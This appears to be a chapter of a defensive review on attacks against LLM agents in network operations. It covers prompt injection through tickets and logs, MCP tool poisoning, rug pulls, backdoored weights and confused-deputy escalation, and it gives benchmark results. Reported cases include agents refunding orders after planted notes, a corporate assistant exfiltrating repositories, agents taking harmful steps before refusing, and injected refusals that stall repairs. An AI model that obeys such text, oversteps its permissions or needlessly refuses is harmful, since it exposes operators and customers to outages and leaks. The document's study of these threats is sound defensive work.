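*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, distinguishes four attacks on the material that AI agents read. Sanitising text is a good defence against only some of them.

Injected instructions steer the agent through the wording of a ticket, log or document. Masking fields that the agent doesn't need removes any instructions in them. For tickets, the operator could have the web form collect the place, time and symptom from fixed lists, and withhold free text from the agent. This would shut out instructions, but the agent would also miss remarks such as "only on the upper tier, and only since this morning", which may identify the fault. Someone could still use the lists to report a fault that doesn't exist.

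**False telemetry** need not contain any instructions. Someone who has compromised a base station could make it report zero traffic, and a filter finds nothing suspicious in a zero. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns for this reason that separating instructions from data, even if somebody achieved it, would not fully protect an agent. Bilal and colleagues propose comparing different kinds of evidence. Let φₘ, φₜ and φₗ stand for what the metrics, traces and logs each indicate, and let d measure how far they disagree. The evidence counts as consistent if

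d(φₘ, φₜ, φₗ) ≤ δ

where the operator sets the threshold δ beforehand, using clean data. When the disagreement exceeds δ, the system looks for confirmation or gives the agent less freedom to act.

In the stadium case, if the cell had really failed, its phones would have moved to neighbouring cells. The gate should therefore hold the restart if a cell reports no traffic while its neighbours carry their ordinary loads. This check makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to falsify several readings consistently. It can't prove that the readings are true, since several sensors can agree and all be wrong. The threshold is also hard to choose. *C-RE-ACT* (2026) covers fault investigation in O-RAN, a RAN design with open interfaces between components from different suppliers. It points out that the normal coming and going of phones can shift the measurements in ways that look exactly like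 an attack.

The planted errors in the AIOpsDoom experiment fall between these two categories. They contained false evidence and a suggested repair, but masking could remove them because they arrived as text in a field.

**Poisoned runbooks** corrupt the written procedures that an agent looks up. In the invented network, an employee of the vendor could rewrite a knowledge-base article so that a common alarm code appears to call for the wrong repair. Sanitising is little help, because the repair is the useful content of the article. The survey recommends accepting only signed or reviewed documents, filtering them by owner and age, and making the agent cite the document behind each proposal. Since the vendor hosts this knowledge base, the operator could review articles only by keeping its own copy. Old tickets need similar care, because the diagnosis agent searches them too. (Poisoned tool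 descriptions, which the next section covers, reach the model by another route.)

**Retrieval jamming** is meant to stop the agent rather than steer it. The attacker adds documents that lead the model to refuse, perhaps by making a routine repair look forbidden, which stalls incident handling. A gate on commands doesn't help, because the harm comes from the agent failing to send a command. During a real outage, that could be worse than a bad repair. A text filter might catch crude blocking documents, but an overcautious filter causes the same stall. Bilal and colleagues suggest limiting refusals, after which the system searches elsewhere or switches to a simpler, safe mode. They also suggest measuring how often refusals halt the work and how long the agent takes to do something useful.

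According to the survey, AIOpsDoom directly tests telemetry manipulation against an operations agent, but much of the other security evidence comes from general-purpose agents. Estimates of how often poisoned runbooks or jamming would work against a network agent are therefore partly guesswork.

### What an outsider can write in a telecom network

Researchers are already building telecom agents that read such data. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, describes MX-AI, in which several language-model agents handle an operator's request after gathering live radio telemetry, logs and the network's topology. The system in *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026) also reads logs and configurations, but with restricted tools and human approval. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026),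 a position paper in favour of such agents, names system logs, suppliers' interfaces and device metadata as routes for prompt injection but does not test them.

These routes are far from equally open. The following breakdown reflects how the systems generally work, and individual operators log different things.

| Source | What an outsider controls | Room for planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble ticket | The whole description | Plenty |
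| Customer website or app | Web addresses, browser description, attempted usernames | Plenty, if the agent reads these logs |
| Setup messages for internet-based calls | Caller's display name, description of the phone's software | A sentence or so |
| Phone's signalling to the network | Device identity number, name of the requested data network, radio measurements | Little: mostly numbers and codes, plus one short name |
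| Base-station counters and alarms | No fields directly, though traffic or interference changes the values | None, but the numbers can mislead |

An operator could find out which of these fields reach its agents by adapting AIOpsShield's setup step. Engineers would use a test phone and a test account to put a marker string in each field, then search the telemetry store for the string.

The results from cloud and security operations are evidence of how the attack would work against a telecom agent, but their percentages don't apply to telecom networks. A telecom agent's model processes its context window in the same way, and the web-style interfaces of a 5G core could log bad requests much as the test applications did. However, subscribers can't normally call those interfaces directly, so planted text would have to pass through the short fields of a phone's signalling. The hotel service is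 the closest comparison, and its poor channel made the attack less successful but didn't prevent it.

The damage would also differ. The agents in the AIOpsDoom experiment had a shell, so a false repair could install an attacker's software. The invented diagnosis agent can only write a report, and the RAN agent behind it has four radio tools. An attacker who planted text might black out a cell, but could not install software through those tools.

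Models newer than the three in these experiments may also resist injection better, as GPT-4.1 did compared with GPT-4o. But neither experiment let the attacker watch the agent's responses and adjust the text, which determined attackers would do where they could. *NetInjectBench* (2026) brings testing closer to the telecom setting by benchmarking indirect prompt injection against tool-using agents in network operations.

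Trouble tickets should be tested first, because filing one takes no technical skill and the diagnosis agent in the invented network reads every one. Pasquini and colleagues note that an attacker who can file tickets has the most control over what the agent reads and when, but their reported trials delivered the injected text through telemetry instead.

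## Third-party tools and tampered components

The vendor that runs the knowledge base in the invented network can send text directly to the diagnosis agent without slipping it into a log, because the agent is already connected to the vendor's server and reads whatever it sends. Anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems can do the same. Anyone who wrote a software package that the server depends on can too, to a lesser degree.

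### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a base station near the stadium raises an unfamiliar alarm code and the diagnosis agent looks it up.

1. The MCP client fetches the vendor's list of tools. The vendor has written each tool's name, such as "search_articles", its description and its argument schema.
2. The client puts them into the model's context window, next to the operator's own instructions and the descriptions of the telemetry and ticket tools.
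3. The model decides to call the tool and fills in the arguments. This happens on the operator's side, but the model goes by the vendor's wording about what each argument should contain.
4. The client sends the call, and the vendor receives whatever the model has put in it.
5. The vendor's code runs on the vendor's machines. The vendor can change that code at any time, and the operator would see no sign of it as long as the name and description stayed the same.
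6. The server returns a result, which enters the context window as a new observation.

Hostile text in a tool's results works like hostile text in a ticket or log. The tool's description and code are new problems because they come with the tool and affect every investigation.

The vendor can also attach annotations, such as one that marks the tool as read-only. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to treat these as untrusted by default and leaves how much weight to give them up to each client.

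### Instructions in a tool's description

Tool poisoning means placing malicious instructions in a tool's description. *MCP-ITP* (2026) treats it as a special form of indirect prompt injection, in which the text reaches the model when the tool is registered, before anyone has called it. In the notation of the first section, the set of tool descriptions D joins the things that determine the model's next action:

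aₜ ~ π(aₜ | oₜ, mₜ, G, D), where D = {d₁, …, dₙ}

Every description in D can influence every action, including calls to other suppliers' tools. As *MCPXKIT* (2025) points out, a malicious tool can therefore affect a harmless one without ever being called.

In the invented network, the vendor's description might claim that telemetry from quiet cells has been unreliable since a software update, and that reports on such cells should recommend a restart. This claim would be in the diagnosis agent's context window during every investigation until somebody removed it, whereas a forged ticket misleads the agent about one fault.

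Attackers can also hide instructions in the descriptions within a tool's argument schema, which shape what the model sends (*MCPThreatHive*, 2026). The knowledge base needs only an alarm code, but a description in its schema could read "the full ticket text, for better matching". The diagnosis agent would then send customers' names and addresses to the vendor through a tool that cannot change anything. *MCPThreatHive* also notes that attackers can hide text in a description with zero-width characters, so a person reviewing it on a screen sees nothing unusual.

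A hostile server can also imitate another server's tool. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that tool names be unique within a server, but two servers can still use the same name. According to *MCPGuard* (2025), a client may then call the malicious version by mistake, because nothing keeps the servers' names apart or checks where a tool came from. If the vendor's server offered a tool with the same name as the operator's telemetry query, the diagnosis agent might call the vendor's tool to check a cell's traffic and accept the result.

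The name "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April 2025. The security company reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor were among those susceptible, and that the flaw could expose sensitive data or lead models to take unauthorised actions. This is first-hand evidence that widely used products had the weakness, but not that anyone had exploited it against a real victim. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, writes that incidents such as data leaks have since occurred in deployments of MCP and agents.

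### Changes after approval

A supplier can pass the operator's review with a harmless tool and alter it later, which security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) defines this as a malicious change that a provider makes to a tool's functions, data access or permission requirements after the user has approved it. In the paper's example, a wallpaper program keeps its name and version number but begins to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds.

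*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several forms of the attack. The supplier may replace the tool's description, reroute calls to another machine, add a back door to the code without changing the interface, or pull in a tampered dependency. It may also make many small changes, none of which would raise an alarm by itself. According to the catalogue, current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

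The way clients handle tool lists makes such changes harder to follow. tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (2026) explains that several popular software kits store the list by default because descriptions take up a lot of the context window and rarely change. Servers can send a notice when their list changes, but some clients ignore it. A stored list only delays a poisoned description, because the client accepts the new text the next time it fetches the list. Changes to the code still take effect at once.

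The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol bars servers from varying their tool lists between connections. This should make it easier for an operator to fetch a server's list separately and check that its agents received the same text. A hostile server could still break the rule, and because clients now normally identify themselves with every request, it could give a clean description to the operator's scanner and a poisoned one to the diagnosis agent.

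An approved catalogue of servers, such as the one Vodafone uses, keeps out unknown suppliers, but by itself it can't show whether an approved supplier's tool still does what it did when it was approved.

### Substituted packages and model weights

Supply chain substitution, in GSMA's sense, can occur in a tool's underlying code as well as in its description. MCP servers are often open-source programs that rely on libraries maintained by volunteers, and *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) warns that a compromised library can put a back door into the server. The vendor might not know that its product had changed.

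The client also depends on third-party components. *MCPThreatHive* cites a flaw (CVE-2025-6514) in mcp-remote, a widely used library for connecting clients to remote MCP servers. If a client connected to a malicious server, the server could run commands on the client's machine without having to deceive a model. If the diagnosis agent used the faulty version, a hostile knowledge-base server could take over the computer the agent runs on, along with any logins stored there.

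Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour. An operator that runs its own model stores them in a file, and an attacker who can replace the file can replace the model. The substitute could behave normally in tests and act differently only when a particular phrase appears in its input. Reading the file would not reveal this, because it contains billions of numbers and no readable rules.

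*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* recommends that operators run openly available, telecom-specific models in their own data centres, so that network data never reaches an outside cloud. Operators must then check the weights for tampering themselves. If another company hosts the model, they have no file to check and must rely on the host not to alter the model without notice.

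### How well poisoned tools work

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares tool poisoning with other kinds of injection. Its benchmark, released in May 2026, simulates more than 50 services in 14 fields, including email, banking, law and telecom. Where the real services have MCP tools, the simulations copy the tools' names, descriptions and formats.

An attacking agent receives a malicious goal, such as obtaining an improper refund. It plants text, watches what the target does and revises the attack over up to ten rounds. A program then checks the simulated service to see whether the refund went through, which is more reliable than asking another model to judge. The researchers developed the attacks against GPT-5.1 and replayed a selection of them unchanged against other models.

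The benchmark has two threat models. In the 1,998 indirect tasks, the user makes a legitimate request, but a third party has planted an attack in material or tools that the agent uses. In the 1,878 direct tasks, the user is the attacker. The indirect tasks are closer to the invented operator's situation, because its supervisor, RAN agent and core agent receive their requests from other agents and staff.

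Chen and colleagues also tested skills, stored packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The rates below cover attacks that used only one channel. Each row lists the agent framework, the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls.

| Framework and model | Data in the environment | Tool descriptions | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 22.2% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
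| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7% | 31.4% | 27.8% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7% | 63.4% | 83.3% |

Poisoned descriptions succeeded more often than planted data with all three models. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat data from the environment as external and are more likely to act on text that comes with their own tools. The skill figures deserve less confidence because they exactly match 15 or 5 successes in 18 attempts, so the comparison may rest on very few tasks. The tasks also differ between channels, and some of the gap may come from easier goals.

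*MCP-ITP* reports that earlier injection methods succeed far less often when attackers move them from a tool's results into its description. This is compatible with DTap's apparently opposite result, because the earlier methods used text that wasn't written for descriptions, while DTap's attacking agent could adapt its wording to them. Operators should therefore be wary of scanners that search tool descriptions only for stock injection phrases.

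Combining channels sometimes helped the attacker. Adding planted data to descriptions raised the success rate from 50.1% to 65.6% with GPT-5.2 in the OpenAI framework, but lowered it from 63.8% to 39.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Combined attacks are hard to spot in review because each part can look harmless. In one attack, a skill contained a command to delete files, a tool description told the agent to use that skill whenever an odd word appeared, and an email supplied the word.

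### DTap's telecom tests

The simulation models a telecom company's customer-service department. It includes customer profiles, account logins, bills, support tickets, email and text-message histories, orders, appointments, a community forum and a list of outages. Its "network operations" tools can only look up, add, edit or remove outage records, which give an area, a description and an expected repair time. A false record would mislead customers and perhaps staff, but it would not change the state of any cell. One of the risk categories is unauthorised changes to network functions and radio settings, but none of the listed tools can make these changes.

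In an attack on GPT-5.2, the attacker added a reply to a thread in the technicians' forum that posed as an internal automation note. When a user asked for a summary of the thread, the agent read the reply, refunded a non-refundable gift-card order, and then delivered an ordinary summary.

The first and last columns of the table below give overall attack success rates. The two middle columns average the published indirect results for four kinds of personal-data leak and for six kinds of unauthorised action: account takeover, fraud, altered finances, network intrusion, ticket abuse and improper refunds.

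| Framework and model | Indirect, overall | Personal-data leaks | Unauthorised actions | Direct, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 20.8% | 48% | 6% | 38.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 83% | 21% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 53.1% | 45% | 52% | 56.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.6% | 0% | 31% | 22.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5% | 80% | 34% | 23.5% |
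| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7% | 90% | 25% | 24.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 70% | 26% | 41.8% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.9% | 0% | 35% | 31.8% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 12.8% | – | – | 45.9% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.4% | – | – | 82.5% |

The overall figures could mislead an operator choosing a model for network control, because they give equal weight to eleven categories, four of which concern personal data. Claude Opus 4.6 looks slightly safer than GPT-5.4 overall because it leaked no personal data, but attackers got it to take unauthorised actions about five times as often. For an agent that can restart cells, unauthorised actions matter more than leaks. Judging by the percentages, each category had only about 10 to 23 attacks, so moderate differences between models could be chance.

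GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were the newest models tested. GPT-5.5 had the lowest indirect rate and completed 89.3% of the harmless telecom tasks, so its resistance didn't come from refusing to work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest indirect rate and completed 93.8% of the harmless tasks. Both ran on OpenClaw, so the difference of about 50 percentage points between their indirect rates came from the choice of model. Changing the framework changed the rate by one point for GPT-5.2, although it made a larger difference in some other fields.

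These rates don't measure how likely an attack on a real operator is to succeed. The researchers kept attacks that had already worked on GPT-5.1, which makes the set harder to resist than a random sample. But they didn't adapt the attacks to each new target, as a determined attacker would, which lowers the rates. Results from tasks about bills and refunds also don't show how a model would respond to a false claim about a radio fault. The nine combinations with published results completed only 30% to 50% of the harmless outage tasks, which hints that operational work may be difficult for these agents.

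DTap counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's whole goal, so an attack counted as a failure may still do damage. In the legal tests, GPT-5.2 resisted 81 direct attacks under the OpenAI framework, but in 22% of those cases it took harmful steps, such as sending an email, before refusing to continue. If a RAN agent restarted a cell and then refused the rest of the request, it would have caused an outage, but the attack would still count as a failure.

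### One protocol across RAN, transport and core

The invented operator uses MCP for every tool in both the radio network and the core. TeleMCP, the Telecom Model Context Protocol, goes further by putting data from the radio network, the core and the transport network (the links between them) into common formats that language-model agents can read. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* supports the idea but warns that a prompt injection at the edge of the network could spread through all three domains, because the protocol unifies how they exchange information.

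The paper illustrates this attack with a diagram but doesn't test it experimentally. In this scenario, hostile text in a system log enters the agent's context window unsanitised, and the agent overrides the policies of every network slice (the virtual networks that share the equipment). The damage is so wide because a single agent has authority over all the slices. That agent could still do the same harm if it reached the three domains through three different protocols.

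A common protocol increases risk in two more limited ways. It encourages operators to use the same client software everywhere, so a flaw like the one in mcp-remote could expose the RAN and the core to attack at the same time. It also preserves text that older connections might have dropped. An adapter that passes only traffic counts would drop a sentence hidden in a log, but a shared format with a free-text field would keep it.

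The protocol also helps defenders, because one gateway can inspect every call and engineers can maintain one set of rules. TeleMCP also filters data before the model reads it. In an O-RAN testing task, an agent with ordinary MCP used more than 1.6 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and TeleMCP cut this by about 81% without losing accuracy. However, the filter selects for relevance, and a well-written false fault report could look relevant enough to pass. The filter would protect the agent better if it let through only numbers and fixed codes wherever the agent does not need free text.

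The hypothetical operator can keep its common protocol if it separates the RAN and core tools that use it. These tools should run on different servers with different logins, as the agents already do, and no server should be able to reach both domains. Using different client software in each domain would also prevent a single flaw from exposing both, but the operator would have twice as much client software to maintain.

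### Signing, pinning and sandboxing

To sign a package, the supplier uses a private key to produce a code that matches only that file. The operator checks the code with the corresponding public key. A valid signature proves that whoever held the private key signed this file and nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the file is harmless. The supplier may be dishonest, someone may have stolen the key, or the supplier may have unknowingly built the file from a tampered library. In tool poisoning and rug pulls, the attacker is often the supplier, so the signature is valid.

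Signatures also give little assurance about remote servers, because the vendor can show the operator a signed copy of its knowledge-base software and run different software on its own machines.

Pinning means accepting only a version that the operator has already reviewed. For a tool description, the operator can calculate a fingerprint h₀ at the time of approval, using a standard function H that gives a different result if even one character changes. The client then permits a call only if

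H(name, description, schema) = h₀

This catches invisible characters as well as visible edits, and it solves the problem *MCP-38* describes, that clients don't report changes. How much it catches depends on who runs the server. The following table applies it to the catalogue's five kinds of change.

| Change after approval | Vendor hosts the server | Operator runs its own pinned copy |
|---|---|---|
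| New description | Fingerprint no longer matches | Arrives only with an update |
| Calls rerouted to another machine | Invisible behind the same address | A network rule can block it |
| Back door, same interface | Invisible | Arrives only with an update, though reviewers may miss it |
| Tampered dependency | Invisible | Arrives only with an update |
| Many small changes | Visible only in the description | Each one needs an update |

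Pinning holds back repairs as well as attacks. An operator that had pinned a faulty version of mcp-remote would stay vulnerable until somebody approved the corrected one. Operators therefore need a component inventory that lists every package, version and model file each agent uses. When a flaw becomes public, they can use the inventory to find the affected agents within minutes, but it can't reveal tampering that nobody has discovered yet.

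The same limits apply to model weights. A fingerprint confirms that the file in use is the one the operator tested. It can't reveal a hidden trigger that somebody built into the model before the tests, because the file would still match.

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only the files and network addresses it needs. It would limit the damage from a back door in a server that the operator runs itself. Running the MCP client in a sandbox would also help contain a flaw like mcp-remote's. Sandboxing has no effect on a poisoned description, because the text reaches the model through a channel that the sandbox has to leave open.

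For the vendor's knowledge base, two simpler measures may achieve more than any of these. MCP lets the application decide how to use the data a server returns, so the operator can replace the vendor's description with one its own engineers wrote before the model sees it. The client can also refuse any argument except an alarm code in the right format, which would keep customers' details out of the request and make it much harder for the agent to attack the vendor's server. Even with both measures, the vendor would still control the text of every article the server returns.

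## Privilege escalation through agents

A vendor employee may be able to take a cell off the air by rewriting a knowledge-base article, without stealing a login or breaking into anything. Neither the employee nor the diagnosis agent that reads the article has a login that can restart a cell. But the diagnosis agent reports to the supervisor, and the supervisor can tell the RAN agent to restart one.

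### Escalation, misconfiguration and confused deputies

Privilege escalation means gaining the power to do something one isn't permitted to do. In conventional systems, a user typically exploits a bug to reach another user's files or take control of the whole machine. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly for agents. If M(q) is the smallest set of actions that would fulfil a user's request q, any action outside M(q) is an escalation. This standard is useful for judging an incident afterwards, but a gate can't enforce it directly because nobody normally knows M(q) in advance.

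Privilege misconfiguration, in GSMA's sense, is a fault in how the operator has set up the system. Suppose the core agent's login could also delete subscriber profiles, which its job never requires. This fault doesn't give an attacker access by itself, but an attacker who took control of the agent could do more harm. The usual remedy is least privilege, which gives each component only the permissions its task needs.

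A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that someone tricks into using them on their behalf. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives an exact definition. Let U be the user, D the deputy, and (o, r) a right r over an object o. D is a confused deputy if

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U), (o, r) ∈ Priv(D),

U sends D a request that causes D to exercise the right. The classic example is a Fortran compiler that had permission to write in a system directory because it kept its statistics there. A user specified the billing file in that directory as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

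In the invented network, U could be a customer, D could be the RAN agent, and the right could be permission to restart cell 14. The customer's false ticket passes through two other agents first, but the result is the same. A deputy can also leak data. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses its access to a personnel database to fetch everyone's salaries for an employee who has no right to see them.

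Operators need different defences against a stolen login and the false ticket. Someone who steals the RAN agent's login has escalated their privileges without using a confused deputy, and the operator should revoke the login. The false ticket works without any misconfiguration, because the RAN agent must be able to restart cells to do its job, so removing unnecessary permissions would not stop that attack.

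Ji and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a third-party search agent that contains hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent can't operate the lock, but the household's smart-lock agent receives the message and unlocks it. Both agents use only their own tools. They also found that text planted in retrieved content could make a benign search agent send the same request.

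This shows that the attack is possible in general-purpose agent software. *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (Gaba, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) treats similar chains in future mobile networks as extrapolations from such work, not as established in deployed systems.

### Calculating an agent's reach

An inventory of permissions would list the diagnosis agent as read-only. To see what an attacker could do through it, an analyst can calculate its reach, which is its own tools plus the reach of every agent it can cause to act:

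R(a) = T(a) ∪ R(b₁) ∪ … ∪ R(bₙ)

Here T(a) is the set of tools that agent a can call, and b₁ to bₙ are the agents it can cause to act, by assigning them tasks or sending them information they act on. If the links form a loop, the analyst counts each agent once.

The RAN agent has four tools and the core agent has two. The supervisor has no tools but can assign tasks to both agents, so it can reach all six of theirs. The diagnosis agent has three read tools and can cause the supervisor to act, so it can reach nine tools, six of which can change the network. The next table repeats the calculation for different designs.

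| Design | Tools the diagnosis agent reaches | Write tools among them | Write tools it can trigger without an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As specified | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Supervisor cannot task the core agent | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Supervisor cannot task the RAN agent | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Reports go to an engineer instead of the supervisor | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All six write tools gated | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| All gated, but small tilt changes automatic | 9 | 6 | 1, within set limits |

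Cutting a link removes some automation along with the risk. Without the link to the core agent, an engineer would have to lower the priority of video traffic by hand, and a false ticket could still restart cells. Gating keeps every link and prevents only the unchecked use of write tools.

The calculation is a worst case. It doesn't measure how likely the supervisor is to believe a false report, and it counts a tilt change and a restart equally. It's also easy to leave out a link between agents. For example, if the supervisor acts on the RAN agent's reports, the RAN agent can influence the core agent too, so its reach rises from four tools to six.

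### Where the requester's authority gets lost

An access token is data that a program sends with a request to show what it is allowed to do. Its scope is the list of operations it permits. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it. In delegation, one party lets another act on its behalf, ideally by passing on a token with a narrower scope.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of authority that runs from a human, through the organisation operating the system, a main agent and its sub-agents, to a tool. Every action at the end of the chain should trace back to something the human delegated. The chain can break in the invented network as follows.

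1. An engineer signs in and asks the supervisor to restore coverage around the stadium without restarting any cells. The engineer's own permissions cover only that district.
2. The supervisor passes the job to the RAN agent. The district and the ban on restarts are now only words in a task description.
3. The RAN agent misreads the task and uses its own login to request a restart in another city.
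4. The restart tool accepts the login, which is valid for every cell, and carries out the command.

The system loses the engineer's authority at the second step. At the fourth, the tool can authenticate the RAN agent as the caller, but it can't tell whether the engineer authorised the restart, because it has received nothing from the engineer. Delegation can also hide where an instruction came from. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), common agent software presents a delegated task to the sub-agent as a user's message, even if its content came from a tool.

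With a narrower token, the tool would refuse this restart whatever the model had read. The supervisor could exchange the engineer's token for one that records the engineer as the source and allows the RAN agent only to change tilt and transmit power on four named cells for ten minutes. OAuth Token Exchange, an existing internet standard, can record who is acting for whom, and token formats such as macaroons let a holder add restrictions but not remove them.

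The Model Context Protocol (MCP) only partly protects against privilege escalation through agents. Authorisation is optional in MCP (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports that MCP's authorisation rules tie each token to one server, so a token for the ticket system doesn't work on the configuration system. But the rules don't require a narrower scope at each handover between agents or keep a record of the chain. The paper also found no built-in limits on delegated authority in the default settings of three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, none of which is presented as an authorisation system. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph but only inspected the code of the other two.

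Dantuluri and Sundi then simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. A compromised sub-agent with a shared bearer token could perform all 8,100. With narrowed tokens, it could perform only the actions in its assigned task, 1.5 on average. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, and the result largely follows from how they designed the tokens. Their way of counting is still useful. If the invented operator had 2,000 cells, the RAN agent's login would cover 8,000 combinations of tool and cell, while the token for the stadium job would cover eight.

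These benefits depend on the task being legitimate. *DelegateGuard* (2026) attributes confused deputies to delegation without narrowing, in which a subtask inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it for too long. But if the supervisor accepts a false ticket for a restart of cell 14, it will request a narrow, short-lived token for a restart that isn't needed. Surapani and colleagues suggest tracking the origin of information separately from authority, since a ticket can influence a decision without giving anyone permission to make it.

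In a fault-management system, the work often starts with a ticket from a customer who has no authority over cells, so the supervisor has to rely on a standing permission to repair faults anywhere. *DelegateGuard* has a trusted component turn the user's authorisation into the first, broadest grant. The invented operator could adapt this by having ordinary software issue a grant for each ticket, limited to cells near the reported location and excluding restarts. An attacker could still choose the location, but one ticket would no longer expose the entire network.

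### Mandiant's test

In a security test published in September 2026, the Google-owned security firm Mandiant manipulated a company's internal AI assistant without needing it to exceed its permissions. The assistant managed code repositories and the systems that build and release software. The testers persuaded it that it was taking part in an authorised security test, then gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) draws on the firm's investigations and tests, and Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes this test.

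The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them to the testers' outside GitHub account. It had permission to read the code and to connect to GitHub, which the company had approved as a destination, and the testers supplied the permission to write to their account. The company's rule restricted which websites the assistant could send data to, but not whose accounts on those websites.

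The published description omits the model's name and the number of attempts the testers needed, so it can't be used to estimate how often such an attack would work. Mandiant's experience extends beyond this assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* reports that in several tests, the firm's staff tricked their way into a company and then had the company's authorised AI systems steal data and change policies.

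*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent may use and deciding whether it may make a particular call with particular values. The paper examined three agent software packages: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three restrict the available tools, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. In a demonstration with a mock payment service, LangChain's default software redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A gate with a list of the merchant's verified accounts refused the same call.

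Such lists work well when there are few correct values, as with a company's own GitHub accounts. They're less useful for restarts, because every cell in the network is a legitimate target at some point. Restarts therefore still need the rules described earlier, which are based on network state.

### The propose-commit split

Bilal and colleagues recommend a propose-commit split, in which the model drafts a change and a gate outside its control determines whether it is applied. The stadium repair could proceed as follows.

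1. The RAN agent drafts new tilt and power settings for the neighbouring cells, with the evidence for them and the old settings needed to undo the change. It has no login for the write tools.
2. The gate checks the draft against written rules. The cells must belong to the assigned task and the values must be within set limits.
3. The gate fetches current readings itself and tests conditions that must always hold, such as continued coverage in every district. It may also try the change on a digital twin.
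4. If many customers could be affected, an engineer reviews the exact settings and the raw readings, then approves or refuses.
5. The gate issues a token that is valid for a few minutes and only for this change. The token contains a fingerprint of the approved settings, so any later edit invalidates it.
6. A conventional program applies the change to one cell and watches for dropped calls. It then continues with the other cells or restores the old settings.
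7. The program records the outcome in a protected log, alongside the draft and the approval.

The token needs to expire quickly because the network keeps changing. A restart that was harmless when the engineer approved it could cut off thousands of people twenty minutes later, after a match has ended. The operator also has to cancel the RAN agent's old login, or the agent could use it to bypass the gate.

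Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* presents the split as an alternative to prompt-based defences, which are brittle because they leave security to the model. The split moves that responsibility to the gate, which can have faults of its own. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's payment gate let through an amount that was "not a number" because its comparison with the spending limit didn't handle that case. After a correction, the gate blocked all 48 evasions in the paper's fixed test set.

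There is little evidence yet on how well the whole process works, from proposing a change through independent checking and execution to rollback. Bilal and colleagues' review included 13 studies of language-model systems for network or IT operations. Five of these systems could propose changes or carry them out within limits, but no study tested the whole process.

### A harmful change that satisfies every rule

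Suppose the gate automatically permits tilt changes of up to one degree. An attacker who files a series of false tickets might get the same antenna lowered by one degree ten times. Each change would satisfy the rule, but the last few could leave a street without coverage.

A limit on the total would prevent this. If x₀ is the tilt that engineers last approved and x the proposed tilt, the gate can require

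|x − x₀| ≤ L

where L is the largest total change that the operator will accept without a review. The gate would need similar limits for groups of cells, since small changes to several antennas can open a gap between them. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined effects among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. These limits also matter without an attacker. Help Net Security reports that an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000.

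The attacker may also leave the plan intact and change its target. Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL this way. CaMeL is a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. Text planted in that message supplied the attacker's ID instead, so the agent followed the correct plan but gave the attacker access. In a telecom network, the equivalent would be an agent making a suitable repair at the wrong site. A gate that checked the condition of the wrong site would catch this if that site was healthy.

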